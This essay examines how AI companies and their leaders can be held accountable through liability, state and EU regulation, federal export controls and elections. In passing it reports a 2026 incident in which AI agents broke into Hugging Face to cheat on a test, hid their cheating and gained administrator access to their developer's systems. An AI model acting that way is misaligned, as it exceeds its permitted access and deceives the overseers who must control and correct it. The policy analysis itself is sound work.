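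For a few offences, the responsible corporate officer doctrine allows prosecutors to convict an executive without proving that he knew of the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rodents in warehouses belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, received a warning letter and left the problem to subordinates, and inspectors later found rodents again. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. Park could have raised the defence that he was powerless to prevent it.

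Park's fine was $250. More recently, two executives of an egg producer, Austin and Peter DeCoster, were sentenced to three months in jail over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors didn't claim they knew the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine would suit AI companies, because ignorance of a warning wouldn't by itself excuse a chief executive. But it applies mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offences. Legislators would have to make particular AI safety failures a crime and extend the doctrine to them. Many lawyers also object to imprisoning people who didn't know about an offence, and judges may be reluctant to jail them for more than a few months.

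### The price of breaking the law

If leaders rarely pay personally, liability has to influence them through the company's money. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for using copyrighted books to train its models. Edelson PC, which helped negotiate the deal, called it the largest reported recovery in an AI copyright case. The Associated Press put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The settlement equals about 0.09% of that value.

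That comparison understates the settlement's burden, because investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion when it agreed to pay. The settlement was 0.8% of that valuation, which is still modest. Each co-founder now owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, so their share of a similar payment would be roughly $21 million out of a stake worth $25 billion.

A judge had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on the books but not download them from pirate libraries. The settlement covered almost 500,000 books, and American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It settled for around $3,000 a book. The large damages set by statute gave the authors bargaining power that an injured person usually lacks.

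To deter a company, damages also have to account for harm that never leads to a successful claim. If only one victim in four sues successfully, a company that pays each winner what she lost has paid for a quarter of the harm. Damages would have to be four times the loss for the company to pay for all of it. Secret settlements make it harder for the next victim to learn that she has a case, though they don't change the sum a company pays.

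### When the harm is larger than the company

Even perfect courts can't make a company pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company might cause more harm than it is worth, it ignores the excess and spends too little on safety.

Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion faces a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society (1% of $10 trillion). If the developer is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for a disaster however careful it was, the precaution saves it only $17.5 billion (1% of $1.75 trillion), because it can't pay more than it is worth. It will refuse the precaution if it costs more than $17.5 billion, although society would gain at any cost below $100 billion.

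Negligence law does somewhat better than strict liability in this example, although strict liability sounds tougher. A developer that takes the required care owes nothing even if disaster follows, while a careless one has a 2% chance of losing its whole value. Taking care therefore saves a developer $35 billion in expected damages.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth it to society? | Would a strictly liable company take it? | Would a company liable only for negligence take it? |
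| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $30 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| $50 billion | Yes | No | No |
| $120 billion | No | No | No |

The advantage of negligence depends on courts knowing which precautions were worth taking, and it shrinks if a careless company can show that the disaster would have happened anyway. Both rules fail for the $50 billion precaution, and the real gap is probably wider, because a company's market value would collapse after a disaster and leave less for the victims.

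The problem also arises in cases far smaller than trillion-dollar disasters. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over minors' deaths and trouble earning revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its founders had returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, which Garcia alleged in her complaint left behind "a shell of a company". Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits, and unsecured claimants share whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. Garcia therefore took a sensible precaution by also suing Google.

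### Four proposed repairs

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes punitive damages for near misses. Weil argues that if nobody can collect after a catastrophe, courts should charge for the risk earlier, when the same kind of carelessness causes a smaller accident. In the example above, the company could not pay for $8.25 trillion of the harm. If there are 1,000 minor accidents for every catastrophe, each minor accident should carry an extra $8.25 billion in damages.

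However, the amount owed depends almost entirely on the ratio of minor accidents to catastrophes, which nobody knows. If our imaginary company lost control of its agents 80 times, about as often as OpenAI has admitted to, it would owe $660 billion at 1,000 minor accidents per catastrophe and $660 million at a million. Many of those incidents also hurt nobody who could sue. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The Court does allow judges to consider harm that could have happened, which gives Weil's idea some support, but awards in the billions for a small accident would probably need new legislation and would face a constitutional challenge.

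Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk every year, even if nothing went wrong. An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect a developer's tests, and it could charge more if the testing was careless. The model is nuclear power. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion. But the law also caps the industry's liability, leaving victims or the government to bear catastrophic losses above the cap. Insurers worldwide usually pay less than $200 billion a year for natural catastrophes, so they couldn't cover a $10 trillion loss. They also have little past data on AI accidents, and several American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies. Compulsory insurance could still work for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars.

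Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove what a careful AI developer would have done, which is hard when most of the evidence is inside the company. Developers would also have a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, as well as to run them more carefully. Petrin objects that AI isn't inherently dangerous and that its risks vary too much for one general rule, although he accepts that narrower versions may be appropriate. A law limited to autonomous hacking tests, for example, would meet much of that objection. The judgment-proof problem would remain, because the company might still be unable to pay the damages.

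The law can reach leaders directly by requiring them to certify facts personally. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company have had to certify its financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to ten years in prison. A similar law could require an AI company's chief executive to certify, before a major release or a hazardous internal test, that the promised safety checks took place and that he had read the unresolved warnings, so he could not later claim that they never reached him.

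Requiring executives to certify their companies' financial reports has a mixed record. The first chief executive charged with false certification, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 despite an enormous accounting fraud. Executives also protect themselves by making subordinates sign their own certificates, which can reduce certification to paperwork. Certifying AI safety would be harder still, because no standard for a safe model is as good as the agreed accounting standards for profit. A sensible law would therefore require leaders to certify facts, such as which tests a model failed, rather than promise that it is safe. Petrin, by contrast, expects managers' personal fault to matter less as AI takes over more decisions, and wants the law to judge the company as a whole. The two approaches are compatible if the company is liable for its failures and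 its leaders are accountable for the few decisions that the law reserves to them.

### Should liability be the main check?

A major advantage of liability over rules written in advance is that nobody has to forecast the technology. A legislature in 2022 would have had trouble writing a rule about chatbots that encourage delusions, or agents that break into another company to cheat on a test. A court can apply negligence law to both after they happen. The developer, which understands its systems best, decides which precautions are cheapest and pays if it is wrong. Courts can also move quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over a former partner who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, and within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker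 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

These are good reasons to rely on liability for harms that happen often, injure identifiable people and cost less than the company is worth. The harms in the chatbot cases fit that description, and if the plaintiffs start winning large verdicts, developers will have a strong financial reason to change their products.

Legal liability works less well for catastrophes, because money can't compensate the dead and a large enough disaster might leave no working court or surviving claimant. In that case, the threat of a lawsuit adds little to the fear of the disaster itself. Leaders who think the disaster is unlikely, or who expect a rival to cause it if they don't, may take the risk anyway. Tort law's usual strength is that it helps people learn from accidents, but this requires that the first serious accident be survivable.

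## Can regulators stop a developer, and who checks the regulators?

Courts mostly act after somebody is hurt, but a regulator can set conditions in advance, demand reports while a model is still in testing and, if the law allows it, keep a dangerous model off the market. The rules that matter most to frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In 2026 the US government also found a much faster way to stop a model that required no new statute.

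### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months.

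The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

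Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, reproduced by Public.Law, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue for it. SB 53 gives no official the power to halt training, block a release or withdraw a model.

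Supporters of this approach think governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that acting early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

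The July 2026 incident was an early test of whether the law gathers the right evidence, and the law failed. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The definitions suggest why. The law is meant to cover unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one did far less than $1 billion of damage. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can count without an injury, and the agents did try to hide their cheating. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not have happened in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and a company could dispute both points.

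OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, becoming the first major developer to request changes to a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the episode in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal controls.

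### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

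OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous.

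The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public action under SB 53 appears to have followed. Whoever is right about the wording, the law gives companies an incentive to promise less or to be vague, because California enforces promises that the companies write themselves, and weaker or vaguer promises make them harder to sue. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

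California sued OpenAI in November under older laws that let a judge order a company to change its conduct. So California can in practice restrict a developer's tests, but it has to persuade a court first.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Its definitions are nearly the same as California's, but it is stricter about when developers must report. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer decides that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore has less to gain by delaying a formal conclusion. The Act defines a critical safety incident as California does, so it probably would not have covered the July attack either.

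New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot sue under the Act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), can write detailed rules. California's attorney general has no comparable rulemaking power.

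A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement consists mainly of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office has no power to refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to an excerpt of the bill from the New York State Senate.

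The first version of RAISE, which the governor signed in December 2025, was much stronger. It prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, as Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) records. The March 2026 amendment replaced this version before it took effect.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law and the same maximum penalties. It also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). An audit would address the main weakness of California's approach because someone outside the company would check whether it had kept its promises. The GW Regulatory Studies Center regards the three laws as complementary parts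 of one regime that is surprisingly close to the EU's.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the three regulators. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused,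 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that disobeys, or that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses, did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

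The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet, which is unsurprising after four months. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an accident like the July incident any better than SB 53 does.

| | California | New York | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers in force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
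| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and file a disclosure statement | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
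| Power to withdraw a model | None in SB 53 | None in RAISE | Yes |
| Public enforcement so far | One complaint by a watchdog, no known penalty | None, not yet in force | No known fine |

### What a $1 million fine costs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $30 billion a year, or about $57,000 a minute. At that rate, a $1 million fine equaled about 17 and a half minutes of revenue. It probably equals less time now, because the company has grown. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement equaled about one second of revenue per day.

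The maximum European fine is 3 per cent of a developer's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is 11 days of revenue, or about $900 million at Anthropic's April revenue rate.

A small fine by itself would not persuade a chief executive to delay a valuable model for even one day, but it can still have some effect. If a court found that a company had broken its own safety framework, injured people could use the finding in their lawsuits, and investors might ask whether the prospectus was accurate. A prosecutor could also count several violations from one episode.

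### How Washington stopped two models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

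Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a sensitive product or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that serves millions of people online can't easily sort them by nationality, so a restriction aimed at foreigners may force it to withdraw a model from everyone. It's debatable whether using a model over the internet amounts to exporting it, but few executives would want to test the question, because a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Leaders therefore face a personal risk under export law that they don't face under SB 53, RAISE or the AI Act.

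These events show that a government can, within days, stop one of the world's leading developers from offering its best models. The leaders of such companies still depend on the state's permission to operate, regardless of their voting rights.

They don't settle whether a government would stop the right thing. Anthropic's two models were still off the market when OpenAI's responders noticed the suspicious activity that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody in government intervened, presumably because nobody there knew about it. Export controls also suit releases better than experiments, since a company can run a reckless test on its own computers without exporting anything. The federal government had authority and speed but lacked information. California's quarterly summaries are an attempt to supply that information, but they go to an office that has no power to stop a developer.

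### Will federal law replace the states'?

Congress could give the government clearer legal authority to stop a model. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

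The Senate draft would also preempt, or override, state AI laws. An earlier House draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have done so for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Neither draft appears to have become law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop an earlier proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by executive order.

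Companies reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules, but the objection is weaker for frontier safety than for most subjects because the states have largely copied one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, even as the federal government has opposed the states' efforts.

Accountability depends more on whether the only remaining regulator would act. Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority, citing its record of gridlock on data protection and AI (Reuters, 2026, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). A federal law that let officials block dangerous models would constrain developers more than SB 53's small fines, but only if officials were willing to use it fairly. Their treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they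 would.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic had supplied the Defense Department with its Claude models, including for classified work. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February 2026, after a deadline passed without agreement, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk".

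Congress created this power to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and people had mostly seen it as a defence against foreign adversaries. Once the designation applied, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth went further and declared that they could not do any business with Anthropic.

The government made a serious argument that elected officials and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. It also argued that a supplier that set its own conditions on use might alter or disable a model during an operation. Many people who distrust the administration would still hesitate to let a chief executive set limits on national defence.

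Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She accepted that the department was free to stop buying Claude, which could have addressed its stated worry about military operations. But she found that the government had gone much further, probably to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also found that the government had probably exceeded its statutory power and denied the company a fair chance to respond.

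A federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case, giving weight to the military's needs during a conflict. In August 2026, more than five months after Hegseth's announcement, a federal ruling went against the designation.

Judicial review therefore worked, though slowly. The case also complicates the idea that regulation makes AI companies more careful. Officials used a security power against a company because it kept restrictions on its product, so a leader who wanted to avoid trouble with the government would have removed those restrictions. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

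### Courts, records and legislatures

A company that objects to a US federal agency's decision can usually ask a court to set it aside as unlawful, unreasoned or unsupported by the evidence. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes a new regulator's orders easier to challenge. In Europe, companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine.

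Courts have little power to review export controls. Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so companies are mostly limited to arguing that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers. Courts may also act too slowly. Anthropic waited 27 days after Hegseth's announcement for its first protection from a court, and the export restriction lasted only 19 days. A government can therefore stop a model, extract concessions and lift the restriction before any judge rules, and the company may then prefer to avoid further conflict.

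Judicial review is also lopsided. A developer can sue over an agency's decision to block its model, but members of the public can rarely sue over an agency's failure to block one. American courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If California ignored a credible complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project could criticise the attorney general but probably could not make him act.

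Public-records law could help outsiders check whether regulators are doing their jobs. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The act exempts classified material, trade secrets and much internal deliberation, and all three exemptions are likely to apply to records of advanced AI tests. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding information about its voluntary framework in early November.

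Regulators have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of the hacking or bioweapon tasks a model can perform might help attackers, and companies would share less if rivals could read what they submit. But those reasons don't justify hiding who decides, what standard a model must meet, how long a review may last or how a company can appeal. Without that information, neither a developer nor the public can tell whether officials treat two similar models alike.

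The state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, similarly exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records laws. If a developer had warned California in the spring that its agents were getting out of control, the public might never learn that the state had been told. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but the law covers so few companies that totals vague enough to protect their identities will probably also reveal little about the regulator.

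Congress can see more than the public can. It can question officials, examine secret material in closed session, commission audits and cut an agency's budget. But, as in its dealings with Altman, the majority decides whom to compel, and members of the president's party seldom want to embarrass him. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, are supposed to be less partisan. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

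### Regulators who are too close to the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A regulated industry has a large stake in its rules, while each member of the public has only a small one, so the industry invests far more in influencing the rules.

The history of SB 53 fits this pattern in part. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, SB 53's sponsors then narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which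 developers the law covers. Another legislative analysis records that amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original. The change to the incident categories looks especially damaging after July 2026, since an earlier draft might have covered a loss of control that injured nobody. Still, the compromise isn't necessarily evidence of regulatory capture, because some opponents sincerely feared that SB 1047 would hurt open-source developers and small companies, and passing a weaker law can achieve more than holding out for a stronger one that fails.

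Regulators also depend on developers in a subtler way, for expertise. Few people understand how frontier models work, and most of them work for the developers or might want to. *Trust but Verify* illustrates how small this field is. Since working on it, one author has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, and a regulator that refused to hire anyone with industry connections would understand very little about the technology. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to antagonise it.

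Industry funding threatens regulators' independence less than it might seem to. Developers will pay for New York's new office, but the state sets the charge and a company can't withhold it after an unwelcome decision. Bank supervisors are funded in much the same way. California is building expertise as well. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that he was "beefing up" his office through a programme for AI oversight and accountability. Nine months later he sued the state's best-known AI company, which a captured regulator wouldn't have done.

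Governments may also come to depend on a developer's products. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a security risk but allowed up to six months to phase out its models, presumably because it couldn't replace them immediately. The department had other suppliers, but if one developer moved far ahead of the rest, officials might find it much harder to punish that company.

### Regulators who use their power politically

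Political misuse is a different failure, in which a regulator has plenty of power but uses it for the wrong reasons. The supply-chain designation is the clearest example so far, because a court examined the government's explanation and found that the designation was probably retaliation. The export restriction on Anthropic's models may have been a sound response to a dangerous capability, but retaliation is hard for outsiders to rule out because the company was already fighting the administration in court and the testing framework is shrouded in secrecy.

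Curi thought that the Federal Trade Commission's demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence is mixed, because the commission has also sent demands to OpenAI and to people at other companies, and has said it will send more. It describes the inquiry as an ordinary investigation of consumer harm, and a summer of security incidents gave it reason to investigate even without a political motive. However, Trump removed both of the commission's Democratic members in March 2025, so it has no Democrats to object if the motive is political.

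Foreign governments can also put pressure on regulators. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Less than three weeks later, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. EU officials will presumably take this into account if they ever consider withdrawing an American model.

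The US government can already stop a model, under statutes written for other purposes and with few safeguards. People who think governments shouldn't have that power won't remove it by refusing to pass a specific law. Older regulators offer a better pattern. When the US Food and Drug Administration orders a company to recall contaminated food, it must have found a reasonable probability that the food would cause serious harm, and the law requires a hearing within two days. A comparable rule for AI would let officials stop a dangerous model as quickly as the Commerce Department did in June, but they would have to state a reason that a judge could check before the restriction had achieved its purpose.

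The two dangers are also reasons to have more than one regulator. A company can more easily win over a single agency than several, and a president who wants to punish a critic or protect a friend has no authority over California's attorney general or the European Commission. Federal officials had brought no case over the July 2026 incident by November, but California could still sue. The drawbacks are some duplication and, occasionally, a rule that one government imposes and another resents. These seem acceptable until there is a federal regulator that can stop a model and has to explain why when it does.

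## Can voters constrain AI companies?

Voters don't choose the heads of AI companies, but they do elect officials with power over those companies: legislators, who write laws and issue subpoenas; governors, who sign or veto bills; the president, who directs the Commerce Department; and, in most states, the attorney general. California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI, and voters could have chosen someone who would not have sued.

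### From a vote to a chief executive

An election can constrain a chief executive only if voters care enough about AI for it to affect their vote and can tell which candidate would act. That candidate then has to win and either use an existing power or persuade enough colleagues to create a new one.

Elections can fail to turn voters' views on AI into limits on AI companies for several reasons. Voters may care about AI but care more about their grocery bills. A voter also has only one vote per office, which must cover taxes, abortion, immigration and AI together. If she wants strict AI rules and low taxes and no candidate offers both, she may vote based on taxes, and the winner won't learn her view of AI from her vote. Campaign money can also change which candidates she hears about or scare politicians away from the subject of AI.

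Fixed terms also limit voters, who can't call an election when something goes wrong. OpenAI happened to disclose the July 2026 incident less than four months before the midterm elections. If the incident had happened that winter, after the midterms, the next federal election would have been almost two years away. Even in November 2026, only about a third of the Senate was up for election, and the presidency wasn't.

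Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. The most immediate consequence for AI executives is that Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027 and can subpoena Sam Altman to testify, instead of asking Republicans to schedule a hearing. A new AI law, however, will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

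### What the AI committees raised and spent

AI companies and their investors tried to influence these elections mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Many super PACs work alongside nonprofits that can campaign on issues without naming their donors.

Leading the Future, the largest AI influence network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public filings show less. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, records $75.1 million raised by the main committee and $37.6 million spent by the network on 50 races. Some of the difference may be money held by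 an affiliated nonprofit. Almost all the disclosed money came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together.

Meta put $65 million into four committees that work on state elections, its largest election investment up to then, but took $25 million back. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the committees refunded the money in July and August. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them. By June the four committees had spent only $1.9 million, in Texas and Illinois, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta's California group later spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

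The Public First network wants stronger AI safeguards. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections (Transformer, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). The condition may have less effect than it seems, because a gift that pays for issue campaigns can free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its employees also gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the network's super PACs. By late October the network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races (Citation Needed, *Public First*).

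AI super PACs, including smaller groups, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's data as reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

### Alex Bores and the other races

More than a quarter of that money went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent an estimated $13 million to $15 million supporting him, and other pro-safety groups brought the total on his side to about $19 million.

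Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI agenda, so Leading the Future still faced an opponent after defeating Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The race was the most expensive contest over AI regulation of the election cycle, and it ended before the public learned of the July 2026 incident.

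Both networks spent much less on the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows the main competitive races they entered, using figures from Sataua and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
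| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
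| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
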